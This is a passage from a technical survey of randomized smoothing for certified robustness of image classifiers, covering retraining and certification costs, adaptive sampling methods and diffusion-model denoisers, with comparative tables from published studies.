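Students inheriting their teachers' limits is a particular problem for large models. The aim is to use a network better than any already trained on noise, so a good enough teacher may not exist. Vaishnavi and colleagues worked mainly with convolutional networks and write that transfer to and from vision transformers needs further study.

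### What repeating pretraining would cost

Large vision models get most of their ability from pretraining, a long first stage of training on a very large collection of images. Developers then adapt the pretrained model to specific tasks. Adding noise to every pretraining image would mean running that first stage again.

OpenAI trained its largest CLIP vision transformer for 12 days on 256 V100 GPUs, which is 3,072 GPU-days. Salman and colleagues probably needed about 8 GPU-days on the same kind of GPU to train a ResNet-50 on noisy images, so the CLIP run took nearly 400 times as much GPU time.

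The next table applies the cost model to both networks at $2 per GPU-hour, assuming that noise does not lengthen the training schedule and that each run succeeds the first time.

| Training run | GPU-days (V100) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, plain noise, one noise level | 8 | $400 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, plain noise, three noise levels | 24 | $1,200 |
| CLIP vision transformer, plain noise, one noise level | 3,072 | $147,000 |
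| CLIP vision transformer, plain noise, three noise levels | 9,216 | $442,000 |
| CLIP vision transformer, SmoothAdv (P = 3.6), three noise levels | 33,000 | $1.6 million |

The CLIP estimates optimistically assume that a model can learn to match pictures with captions just as quickly when the pictures are noisy. The ImageNet experiments don't show whether it can. If CLIP needed twice as many passes through the data, every CLIP figure would double. Newer processors would reduce the number of GPU-days, but they also cost more per hour.

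Nearly all of the $147,000 pays for repeating training that OpenAI had already done on clean images. A developer who is about to pretrain a model could therefore add noise with almost no extra compute, but one who decides to add it after pretraining has to pay for a second run.

Fine-tuning an existing model on noisy images costs much less than training one from scratch because it needs far fewer passes through the data. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier with 305 million weights for one pass through 2% of ImageNet, which took 5.6 GPU-hours on RTX 4090 cards, or about $11 at the assumed price. Their classifier had an easier task than one trained directly on noisy images, because a separate denoising model cleaned each image first.

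### Putting the noise into pretraining once

The cost of a noisy pretraining run would be easier to justify if the same run could serve every noise level and many later tasks. Two studies test on ImageNet whether one run can do this.

Wu, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising Masked AutoEncoders Help Robust Classification*, add noise to masked autoencoding, a standard form of pretraining in which a network learns, without labels, to reconstruct images that are mostly hidden. They add Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25 to each image and then hide three quarters of its patches. An encoder processes the remaining noisy patches, and a smaller decoder uses the encoder's output to reconstruct the whole clean image. The encoder thus has to learn both what images usually contain and how to ignore noise.

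After pretraining, Wu and colleagues discarded the decoder, added a classification layer to the encoder, and fine-tuned all the weights on noisy labelled images with the consistency loss. They pretrained only at σ = 0.25 and fine-tuned the same encoder for the other noise levels. The next table compares their two networks with Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50 on ImageNet, at the best noise level for each radius.

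| Radius | ResNet-50 (26 million weights) | ViT-B (87 million) | ViT-L (304 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 69.6% | 73.6% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57.9% | 64.6% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 47.8% | 53.7% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 35.4% | 41.5% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 22.5% | 27.5% |

The larger network certifies nearly as many images at a radius of 0.5 as an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies correctly without any attack. The networks also differ in size, architecture, loss function and data augmentation, so not all of the gain comes from noisy pretraining. But the results show that a network with 304 million weights can learn to classify noisy images very well from ImageNet's 1.28 million training images alone.

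Wu and colleagues give the cost in passes through the data. They pretrained the smaller network for 1,100 passes and the larger one for 1,600, and then fine-tuned for 100 and 50 passes. A rough conversion to GPU-days is possible by counting multiplications:

1. A vision transformer uses each weight about once per patch, and a 224 × 224 image has 196 patches. The 304-million-weight encoder therefore needs about 60 billion multiplications for a full image, compared with about 4 billion for a ResNet-50.
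2. During pretraining the encoder processes only the 49 visible patches, which takes about 15 billion multiplications. The decoder adds about 5 billion.
3. At 20 billion per image and 1,600 passes, pretraining takes about 90 times as much arithmetic as the 90-pass ResNet-50 run.
4. Fine-tuning for 50 passes, with two noisy copies per image, takes about 17 times as much as the ResNet-50 run for each noise level.

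Pretraining once and fine-tuning for three noise levels would take about 1,100 GPU-days at the speed of Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 run. OpenAI's CLIP run did between five and six times as much arithmetic per GPU-day, and at that speed the total would be about 200 GPU-days. The cost would therefore be between $10,000 and $53,000. Pretraining accounts for roughly two thirds of that, so pretraining separately for each noise level would more than double the cost.

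The second study, *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), tries to avoid noise in fine-tuning as well. The researchers pretrained a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, using eight V100 processors and 100 passes through the data. For each picture, they drew the noise level at random from a list that included zero, so the network learned from both clean and noisy pictures. They then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and compared different combinations of noise in the two stages.

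| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 97.8% | 10.1% |
| Clean | σ = 0.25 | 77.6% | 69.4% |
| σ = 0.25 | Clean | 94.4% | 21.6% |
| σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.25 | 83.1% | 72.6% |
| Mixed noise levels | Clean, one pass | 96.6% | 65.9% |
| Mixed noise levels | Clean | 98.0% | 71.4% |

After fine-tuning without noise, the network with mixed pretraining kept most of its robustness, while the network pretrained at one noise level lost most of its robustness. Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that the first network had already learned to handle clean images during pretraining, so fine-tuning on them changed it little. A network pretrained only on noisy images has to change a great deal to fit clean ones, and in doing so it loses its ability to handle noise.

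The type of normalisation a network uses also affects whether its robustness survives fine-tuning. After mixed pretraining and clean fine-tuning, certified accuracy was 12.3% with batch normalisation, which most ResNets use, and 71.4% with layer normalisation, which processes each image separately. Batch normalisation relies on stored averages, which shift when fine-tuning leaves out the noisy images. Clean accuracy was 98% in both cases, so a developer who adds noise to the pretraining of a standard ResNet could lose the benefit during fine-tuning without noticing.

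In the cost model, mixed pretraining reduces L from three to one. Qiu and colleagues tested this with noise in both stages, comparing one network trained on mixed noise with three networks that each used a single noise level. The mixed-noise network came within two percentage points of the best of the three at every radius up to 1.0. It certified 57.5% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57.1% for the best single-noise network, and 23.8% at a radius of 1.0, compared with 25.2%. In earlier work on CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues instead pretrained 16 networks on small ImageNet pictures, one for each combination of four noise levels and four attack sizes.

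The absolute numbers in Qiu and colleagues' study are less certain than the comparisons. Their headline result is a certified accuracy of 80.1% at a radius of 0.25, but the table above gives 71.4% for what appears to be the same procedure. Networks with σ = 0.25 in both stages reach 72.6% in one table and 78.6% in another. The method is also weaker at larger radii. At a radius of 1.0, even the headline network certifies only 31.6% of images, compared with 39.6% for SmoothAdv.

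Both studies are small by current standards. A 32 × 32 image has about one fiftieth as many pixels as a 224 × 224 image, and CLIP's training set is about 300 times larger than ImageNet. The results support noisy pretraining but don't show whether it would work equally well at the scale of the largest models.

### Costs other than compute

Some users cannot retrain a model because they cannot change its weights. An online image recognition service, for example, typically accepts pictures and returns labels. This is one reason people are interested in methods like denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues designed to certify existing classifiers without modifying them.

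Repeating pretraining requires the training data, even when the weights are public. OpenAI released CLIP's weights but not its 400 million pairs of images and captions. Even modest datasets can be hard to get. The 500,000 unlabelled images that Salman and colleagues wanted to add to CIFAR-10 for SmoothAdv training were not public, so they had to get them from the researchers who had assembled the collection.

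Retraining also produces a different model, which the owner has to test again. A company may have checked the original's accuracy on particular products, customers or lighting conditions, and those results don't automatically apply to the new model. If the company trains a separate network for each noise level, it has to test and maintain all of them. Vaishnavi and colleagues point out that commercial developers regularly replace their networks to use new data or better architectures. Each replacement would need another round of noise training and testing.

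The most persistent drawback is lower accuracy on ordinary images, which fell by 9 to 32 points for the smoothed ResNet-50s on ImageNet. Using a noise-trained network without smoothing doesn't avoid the loss. In Qiu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, clean accuracy fell from 97.8% without training noise to 82.7%, 64.1% and 38.8% at noise levels of σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The noise-trained networks did better on noisy copies than on clean images because they had been trained only on noisy images. At σ = 0.25, for example, smoothed accuracy was 89.7%, compared with 82.7% without smoothing.

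Someone who wants both certificates and good accuracy on clean images may therefore have to run two models. Mixed training removes part of this problem. Qiu and colleagues' mixed network kept an accuracy of 97.9% on clean images, but its smoothed accuracy still fell as the noise increased, from 88.7% at the lowest noise level to 72.6% at the next.

### For whom is full retraining impractical?

Full retraining of a network the size of ResNet-50 is practical for almost any research group or company, and plain noise training costs hardly more than ordinary training. Researchers who propose cheaper methods often describe certified training as too expensive for regular use. Vaishnavi and colleagues, for instance, call existing methods "an order of magnitude slower than standard training", and in their measurements on CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv and MACER took 46 and 21 times as long as ordinary training.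 But ordinary training on CIFAR-10 costs so little that even these multiples are affordable. The SmoothAdv run that Zhai and colleagues timed on CIFAR-10 took 83 hours on one processor, which costs about $170.

Pretraining and fine-tuning a vision transformer with about 300 million weights on ImageNet would cost tens of thousands of dollars at most, if the estimate above is right. A company or well-funded laboratory could afford that, but a student or small team probably could not, especially if the first training settings failed.

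A system that avoids retraining a large model can still be expensive to build. Sun and colleagues needed about 250 RTX 4090 GPU-days, or $12,000, to build their dual smoothing system around an almost unchanged pretrained classifier. Over 90% of this went into finding the best noise level for each training image. They found that a fifth of the training images would have given nearly the same results.

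Retraining CLIP on noisy images would cost an outside team about $150,000 for each noise level and require a dataset that the team cannot obtain, so the claim that retraining is impractical is correct for outside teams. OpenAI has the data and could easily afford the compute. Its reason for not retraining is more likely the loss of accuracy on ordinary images, which would affect every user, while only some users would want a robustness certificate.

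## What does certification itself cost?

Certification must be repeated for every image, whereas a network is trained only once. Running the standard 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image through the network takes about two minutes on one graphics card. Certifying the whole ImageNet validation set can therefore take several times as much computation as training the network. Predicting a label without a radius takes far less computation, and several methods certify with fewer copies.

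### The bill for one network

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with their ResNet-50 on an RTX 2080 Ti, at about 900 noisy passes per second. Their 500 test images therefore took about 15 hours for each noise level. Certifying all 50,000 validation images would take about 64 GPU-days, roughly five times the 12 GPU-days it took to train the network.

The imbalance is greater on CIFAR-10, where certifying one image took 15 seconds. At that rate, the full test set of 10,000 images takes 42 hours per noise level, while Zhai and colleagues' plain noise training took little more than an hour.

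Certification takes so much computation that most papers certify only a sample of ImageNet. With 500 images and a certified accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so two equally good networks tested on different samples could differ by 5 points. Cohen and colleagues used every hundredth validation image, and later researchers often reuse the same 500, which makes comparisons between networks more reliable.

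### Predicting a label is much cheaper

A user who wants only the smoothed classifier's label can get it from about 100 noisy copies of the image, which still means running the network about 100 times as often as an ordinary classifier does. At σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet predictions took 0.15 seconds each and were right for 65% of images, compared with 67% for the full certification procedure. A service that labels a million images a day would need two of the same GPUs for prediction and nearly 1,300 for certification.

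A company could therefore certify a sample of test images before release and use plain prediction afterwards. It could estimate from the sample how robust the classifier usually is, but it would have no guarantee for any particular new image. To get one, it has to certify the image it receives. If the certified radius is 0.5 and an attacker has changed the image by less than that, the classifier would have given the original the same label.

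### Why cost grows with the model

Certification time is roughly a product of four numbers:

images × noise levels × noisy copies × time per pass.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, confirmed that certification time grows in proportion to the number of copies. Certifying 500 images with a ResNet-50 took 317 minutes at an average of 33,000 copies per image and 1,385 minutes at 144,000.

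Certification takes proportionally longer with a slower network. Lin and colleagues needed 123.5 seconds per image to certify a ViT-B/16 on an A100, a much faster card than Cohen and colleagues used. A vision transformer with 304 million weights does about 3.5 times as much arithmetic per image, so it would take about seven minutes on the same card. Certifying the whole validation set would take about 250 GPU-days, or $12,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. At that rate, certifying 600,000 images would cost about as much as the $147,000 estimated for repeating CLIP's pretraining on noisy images.

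Certification is slow on small devices even with small networks. Lin and colleagues certified CIFAR-10 images on a Raspberry Pi 4 using SqueezeNet, a compact network, and each image took 691 seconds.

Anything a developer adds to the base classifier also runs on every noisy copy. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) averaged the class scores of 3 to 10 networks that differed only in their random seeds. This raised the average certified radius by 5% to 21%, because the networks' errors on each noisy copy partly cancel and p_A rises. Drawing more copies for a single network doesn't raise p_A; it only makes the estimate more precise. But ten networks take ten times as long per copy as one, so Horváth and colleagues save time by running a few networks first and the rest only if those disagree.

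A denoiser can add even more computation. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) put a denoiser with 552 million weights in front of a classifier with 305 million. They report 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 at a batch size of 32. If that figure applies to each noisy copy, certifying one image with 100,000 copies takes 42 hours. If it covers the whole batch, certification takes 78 minutes. They used 10,000 copies and 1,000 test images, which reduces the work by a factor of 500 compared with using 100,000 copies on the full validation set.

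On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues' smaller pair of models processed 825 noisy copies per second. At that rate, certifying an image with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes, and certifying the full test set takes 14 GPU-days per noise level.

### Accepting a smaller radius

The simplest way to save time is to draw fewer copies and accept a looser lower bound on p_A. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so using a hundredth of the copies makes it about ten times larger.

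Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, measured the loss on Cohen and colleagues' networks. The table's last column gives their ImageNet results at σ = 0.5. The times assume Cohen and colleagues' speed, and the other two columns follow from the Clopper–Pearson bound.

| Noisy copies | Time per image | Largest possible radius | Radius if 90% of copies agree | Measured average radius |
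|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 110 s | 1.9 | 0.63 | not listed |
| 10,000 | 11 s | 1.6 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 s | 1.2 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.1 s | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

Seferis and colleagues also derived a rule for the average radius with n copies, as a share of the radius that unlimited copies would give:

share ≈ 1 − 1.64 · z/√n.

Here z is about 3.29 at the usual error rate of 0.1%. The rule gives 95% for 10,000 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 46% for 100, so cutting from 10,000 copies to 1,000 should reduce the radius by about 12%. The measured loss was 13% to 19% on CIFAR-10 and 18% to 30% on ImageNet, depending on the noise level. Part of the gap probably comes from images on which nearly all copies agree. The rule's approximation fails when p_A is very close to 1, where the sampling ceiling limits the radius.

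The loss of certified accuracy depends on the radius. With 1,000 copies at σ = 0.5, no image can be certified at a radius of 1.5, however good the classifier is. Seferis and colleagues estimate that the loss, averaged over radii, is at most z/√n, which is 10 percentage points for 1,000 copies and 3 for 10,000. The estimate assumes that p_A is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, but the losses they measured were smaller.

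Small samples matter most for models that are slow to run. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, certified LLaVA 1.6, which answers written requests about a picture. They paired harmful requests with noisy copies of a picture, used a second language model to judge whether each answer was harmful, and computed a radius for the majority verdict in the usual way. LLaVA had no noise training but could usually still refuse, probably because a refusal depends mainly on the text, which is the same in every copy.

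On four A100 cards, processing up to about 50 noisy copies took a nearly constant 1.6 seconds, because the cards can process that many at once. Processing 100 copies took 2.8 seconds, and 1,000 took 38. Beyond the batch limit, time grows at least in proportion to the number of copies, so 100,000 would take more than an hour. Using 100 copies instead of 10,000 roughly halved the average certified radius and lowered certified accuracy by about 15%.

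### A different number of copies for each image

Using the same number of copies for every image wastes many of them, for example on images whose p_A is too low for any radius. Chen and colleagues choose the number separately for each image:

1. Run the classifier on 1,000 noisy copies and calculate a range that should contain p_A.
2. Look up the smallest number of copies that keeps the radius within a chosen tolerance, such as 0.05, of the one that 100,000 copies would give. Do this for both ends of the range and take the larger number.
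3. Draw the remaining copies and calculate the radius.

Most of the noisy copies go to images with p_A close to 1, where extra copies increase the certified radius most. On 500 ImageNet images at σ = 1.0, allocating copies this way cut certification time from 962 minutes to 250 with a tolerance of 0.05, and to 185 with a tolerance of 0.10.

Giving every image the same 26,000 copies also takes 250 minutes, but the average radius is 0.917, compared with 0.958 for the image-specific method, and one image loses 0.35 of its radius. Equal allocation does slightly better at small radii, certifying 32.6% of images at a radius of 1.0 compared with 31.8%. At a radius of 3.5 it certifies none, while the image-specific method certifies 13.4%.

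The time saved can also be used to certify larger radii. With a maximum of 500,000 copies and a tolerance of 0.10, Chen and colleagues certified 13.4% of images at a radius of 4.0, where the standard procedure cannot certify any. This took 796 minutes, still less than the standard procedure.

The published method has a statistical flaw because it picks the class and estimates p_A from the same copies. The standard procedure avoids this by drawing separate samples. Using only fresh copies for the final count would fix the flaw and require at most 1,000 extra passes per image.

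### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Many users need to know only whether an image is robust at one chosen radius r. At σ = 1.0 and r = 0.5, p_A must exceed 69%. An ideal test needs about 30 noisy copies on average to determine whether it does if the true p_A is 95%, but about 40,000 if the true p_A is 70%.

The standard procedure must fix the number of copies in advance, because its error rate of 0.1% holds only for a single calculation. Recalculating after every copy and stopping at the first favourable result would raise the error rate. Horváth and colleagues allow a few calculations by dividing the error rate among them. They start with a small sample and move to a larger one only if the result is inconclusive. This cut the average certification time by a factor of up to 55.

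Voráček uses confidence sequences, which are ranges for p_A that remain valid however often the user checks them. One way to build them is to imagine a gambler for each possible value of p_A. Before each noisy copy, the gambler bets on whether the classifier will return the top class, at odds that are fair if that value is correct. If the odds are fair, the gambler has at most a 0.1% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 1,000. Voráček therefore rules out any value whose gambler does so, and sampling stops once all the remaining values lie on one side of the threshold.

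On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, this method used an average of 531 noisy copies per image to certify a radius of 0.5, and about 2,150 for radii of 1.25 and 2.0. On a second network trained the same way, it used between 1,665 and 3,932. Horváth and colleagues' method used 1.7 to 3.7 times as many copies on the first network.

The saving applies only to a yes-or-no question about one radius. Estimating p_A precisely still takes many copies, about 200,000 on average to narrow its range to a width of 0.01, which is twice the standard number.

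Lin and colleagues compared several methods on the same noise-trained ViT-B/16 at σ = 0.5. The percentages are certified accuracy on ImageNet.

| Method | Time per image | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 100,000 copies | 123.5 s | 56.5% | 45.4% | 34.6% |
| Image-specific number of copies | 109.9 s | 53.6% | 41.0% | 30.4% |
| Confidence sequence | 24.9 s | 56.4% | 45.6% | 34.2% |
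| Surrogate network | 6.2 s | 58.4% | 48.1% | 34.8% |

The confidence sequence was five times faster than the standard procedure, with almost the same accuracy. The image-specific method saved only 11% of the time and lost about 4 points of accuracy at the larger radii. Its performance here is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' results, in which it saved about two thirds of the time or more and stayed within about a point of equal allocation at similar radii.

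The surrogate network is fastest because it predicts the vote counts instead of running the classifier on noisy copies. Generating its training examples took 180 to 190 hours, so it saves time overall only after about 5,700 images. Lin and colleagues note that it also has no formal guarantee. The same objection applies to their own Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, which takes 10.8 seconds but does not count real votes.

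## Can a denoiser take the place of retraining?

A denoiser can replace retraining at small radii but does less well at large ones. Putting a public diffusion model in front of a large pretrained classifier lets smoothing certify 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 without any further training. A classifier of similar size trained on noisy images certifies more, especially at radii of 1.0 and above. The denoiser also has to run on every noisy copy, and in one set of timings it took about 40 times as long as the classifier.

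### A base classifier made of two parts

Denoised smoothing, the method that Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, leaves the smoothing procedure alone and changes the base classifier. A denoiser D is a network that takes a noisy image and returns an estimate of the clean one. The new base classifier runs D first and the pretrained classifier f second, so the smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(D(x + ε)) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

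The proof of the certified radius assumes nothing about the inside of the base classifier, so it also holds when the base classifier is a denoiser followed by f. The sampling procedure, the radius formula and the weights of f stay the same. The certificate applies only to the smoothed pair, so an attacker who can send images straight to f can still fool it.

Stronger attacks broke earlier defences that tried to remove adversarial perturbations before classification by cropping images, reducing their colour depth or passing them through a trained denoiser. The denoiser in denoised smoothing has an easier task, because it only has to remove random Gaussian noise that the defender added at a known strength. If it does this badly, p_A falls and the certified radius shrinks, but the certificates remain valid.

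### Training the denoiser

Salman and colleagues trained denoisers with two different losses. The reconstruction loss is the average squared difference between the denoised image and the original:

average of ‖D(x + ε) − x‖².

It needs only unlabelled images and does not involve the classifier. But a small error in the pixels can still change the classifier's answer, so the second loss, the stability loss, uses the classifier as a guide:

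1. Run f on the clean image and record its answer.
2. Add noise to the image, denoise it, and run f on the result.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss against the recorded answer.
4. Adjust the weights of D to reduce the loss, and leave f as it is.

Training a denoiser with the stability loss needs no labels, and using the true labels instead gave about the same results. Denoisers trained this way leave strange artefacts in the images, but they allow more images to be certified than denoisers trained only to reconstruct.

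Step 4 requires gradients through the classifier, which only someone with its weights can compute. A company protecting its own model can do this (the white-box setting), but a customer of an online recognition service, who cannot see the weights, cannot (the black-box setting). For the black-box setting, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser on surrogates, other classifiers whose weights they had, and then used it with the classifier they wanted to protect. On CIFAR-10, a denoiser trained from scratch with the stability loss needed 14 surrogates to work well with a network it had not been trained on. One surrogate was enough if the denoiser first learned to reconstruct images and then switched to the stability loss. They used this two-stage training on ImageNet, where training from scratch with the stability loss took too much computation.

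The next table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. The classifier is a ResNet-50 in every column.

| Radius | Denoiser, black-box | Denoiser, white-box | Classifier trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 48% | 50% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 33% | 52% |
| 1.0 | 12% | 14% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 4% | 6% | 29% |

Without a denoiser, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 4%. Denoising recovers more than half of what noise training achieves at that radius, but only a fifth at radius 1.5. On CIFAR-10 the white-box denoiser came much closer to noise training, with 41% against 45% at radius 0.5 and 19% against 21% at radius 1.0. The black-box denoiser reached 20% and 13% at those radii.

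Salman and colleagues also tested four commercial services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose models are secret. They took the label with the highest confidence score as the service's answer, and certified 100 ImageNet pictures using 100 noisy copies of each at σ = 0.25. Adding a denoiser raised certified accuracy on all four services, and denoisers trained on ResNet surrogates generally did best. With only 100 copies, no picture can get a certified radius above about 0.37. The budget didn't allow more, because each copy is a separate request to the service and the standard procedure would need 100,000 requests per picture.

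Training the ImageNet denoiser took 8.8 hours on four V100 GPUs with the reconstruction loss and another 42 hours with the stability loss and a ResNet-50. That is 8.5 GPU-days, or about $410 at $2 per GPU-hour, and each noise level needs its own denoiser. Training the ResNet-50 itself on noisy images probably takes about 8 GPU-days on V100s and certifies far more images. The denoiser compares even worse on CIFAR-10, where stability training took 10 to 26 hours on one GPU, while plain noise training of the classifier takes little more than an hour.

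These denoisers therefore saved no compute for a single small classifier, but they were useful to people who could not or did not want to change the classifier. A denoiser can save compute if it serves several classifiers, as the black-box results suggest it can, or if the classifier takes much more compute to train than a ResNet-50.

### Diffusion models as ready-made denoisers

A diffusion model is an image generator trained to predict the Gaussian noise that has been added to pictures. It generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser, and they did not have to train it because developers of image generators had already trained very good ones.

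The only technical step is to match the two kinds of noise. Smoothing adds noise to an image at full brightness. A diffusion model expects an image that has been dimmed as the noise was added, in the form

√α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · (standard Gaussian noise),

where α_t falls from near 1 to near 0 as the time step t increases. The method then works as follows for each noisy copy.

1. Find the time step at which the ratio of noise to image is the same, which means (1 − α_t)/α_t = σ².
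2. Multiply the noisy copy by √α_t.
3. Run the diffusion model once and take its estimate of the clean image.
4. Give that estimate to the classifier.

For example, the models Carlini and colleagues used take pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as 0 to 1. Noise of σ = 0.5 therefore becomes 1.0 on the model's scale, α_t must be 0.5, and step 2 multiplies the image by 0.71.

A diffusion model needs hundreds of runs to generate a picture from scratch, but for denoising, a single run is faster and works better than the full process. Each step of the full process adds fresh noise, which destroys information about the original image, and the model then fills the gaps with invented detail. The resulting picture is sharp but may show something else, whereas a single run gives a blurry picture that is mostly faithful. A procedure that adds no fresh noise did improve on the single run.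 With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on denoised images from 71.6% to 73.1% at σ = 0.5 and from 50.8% to 54.0% at σ = 1.0, but it took 35 runs of the diffusion model per image.

A diffusion model also handles every noise level. Carlini and colleagues tested whether this breadth reduces accuracy by training seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise. At σ = 0.5, a vision transformer correctly labelled 60.1% of the images denoised by a model trained only at that level. Accuracy rose to 68.1% with a model trained at three levels and to 72.3% with one trained on the full range. Training on a wider range therefore helps, which partly explains why diffusion models beat denoisers built for one noise level.

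### How close it comes to noise training

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined, without changing either model, OpenAI's diffusion model and BEiT-L, a vision transformer with 305 million weights that labels 88.6% of clean images correctly. For each radius, the table compares the combination's certified accuracy at the best noise level with that of two networks trained on noise, Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50 and the transformer that Wu and colleagues pretrained and fine-tuned on noisy images.

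| Radius | ResNet-50, trained on noise (26 million weights) | Diffusion denoiser and BEiT-L, unchanged | Transformer, trained on noise (304 million weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% | 73.6% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 54.3% | 64.6% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 38.1% | 53.7% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 29.5% | 41.5% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 13.1% | 27.5% |

Much of the improvement over the ResNet-50 comes from the better classifier. Carlini and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 transformer that had been pretrained on a larger image collection. When they replaced it with a convolutional network trained only on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 fell from 63.0% to 55.7%.

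The transformer in the last column is a fairer comparison because it is the same size as BEiT-L. The transformer's certified accuracy is only slightly higher at a radius of 0.5 but 10 to 16 points higher at every larger radius, even though it was trained on ImageNet alone and BEiT-L had extra data.

The denoiser compares better with noise training that starts from a clean pretrained model. In *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Jeong and Shin (2023) fine-tuned several versions of the same CLIP vision transformer on CIFAR-10. They trained one on clean images and ran it behind a diffusion denoiser, and trained the others on noisy images and ran them without one. At σ = 0.5, the version with the denoiser had a smoothed accuracy of 75.3% and certified 50.6% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 31.0% at 1.0. For the same three measures, plain noise training gave 69.9%, 45.9% and 24.4%, and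 adding the consistency loss gave 67.7%, 49.2% and 31.2%. On this evidence, a denoiser can match 50 passes of noisy fine-tuning, but not a training programme that included noise from the start.

### How long one certification takes

Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, timed the same diffusion method with a smaller classifier on one A800 processor. Certifying an ImageNet image with 10,000 noisy copies took 3 minutes and 52 seconds. Carlini and colleagues' figure of 1.5 seconds must therefore cover a batch of 32 images, so their larger pair of denoiser and classifier needs about 8 minutes per image for the 10,000 copies they used.

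Almost all of this time goes into the denoiser. A variant, *DiffSmooth* (2023), denoises each noisy copy once and then takes a small extra vote by running the classifier on several points around the denoised image. In Lei and colleagues' timings, going from 5 to 15 votes added 54 seconds, so one run of the classifier over 10,000 images takes about 5 seconds. The denoiser accounts for the other 3 minutes and 47 seconds.

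The extra votes did not consistently improve accuracy. With 15 votes, *DiffSmooth* certified 62.2% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 36.4% at 1.0, compared with 61.0% and 41.4% for the simple method. The slowest variant that Lei and colleagues timed, DensePure, denoises in several steps and repeats the whole process five times per copy. It took 52 minutes per image and certified 64.6% of images at 0.5 and 38.4% at 1.0.

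### Denoised images are not clean images

The remaining weakness at large radii has to do with what the classifier receives. If the noisy image is x + σz, where z is standard Gaussian noise, and the diffusion model estimates the noise as ẑ, the denoised image is

x + σ(z − ẑ).

Any error in the denoiser's estimate of the noise stays in the image. The denoiser is also trained to minimise squared error, so its best output is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. When several different images are plausible, their average is a blur that doesn't look like any of them or like the sharp photographs the classifier was trained on.

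Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, compared 3,000 clean CIFAR-10 images with their denoised versions. The distance between each pair grew with σ, both in pixel values and on a scale designed to match human judgements of similarity. This is an example of covariate shift, in which a model's inputs differ from those it was trained on, and it is a milder form of the mismatch that ruins a classifier's accuracy on noisy images.

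At high noise levels the denoiser can also produce a plausible picture of the wrong object. Carlini and colleagues call this hallucination and suspect that it explains their weak results at a radius of 3. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, Jeong and Shin found that no class won more than half the votes for 43.8% of images, and a wrong class did for another 7.6%. Errors where a wrong class wins are less common but more harmful, because the user receives a certificate for a wrong label.

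Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images reduces the shift. Hedayatnia and colleagues go further and look for the noise patterns that the denoiser handles worst. For each training image, they

1. draw a random noise pattern, add it to the image and denoise the result;
2. run the classifier and compute how the loss depends on the noise pattern;
3. change the pattern slightly in the direction that increases the loss;
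4. denoise the image again with the new pattern, and train the classifier on the result with the original label.

They tested this on ImageNet using a version of BEiT with 87 million weights and the same diffusion model as Carlini and colleagues. The table gives certified accuracy.

| Radius | Unchanged classifier | Fine-tuned, random noise | Fine-tuned, difficult noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 68% | 74% |
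| 1.0 | 54% | 59% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 49% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 30% | 39% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 13% | 22% | 29% |

A small classifier with this training appears to match Wu and colleagues' much larger network. But Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so each figure has a standard error of 3 to 5 points, and the 6-point advantage of difficult noise over random noise at a radius of 0.5 could be partly luck. On CIFAR-10, where they used 500 images and a 110-layer ResNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 rose from 23.0% to 42.8% with random noise and to 46.6% with difficult noise. Most of that gain came from training the classifier on denoised images, rather than from choosing difficult noise.

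Their average certified radii are not comparable with other published ones. They report 1.25 for the unchanged classifier at σ = 0.5, but their certified accuracies imply an average below 1.0 under the usual definition, which counts wrong answers as zero. The reported radii are consistent with averaging over only the correctly labelled images.

### Several noise levels with one denoiser

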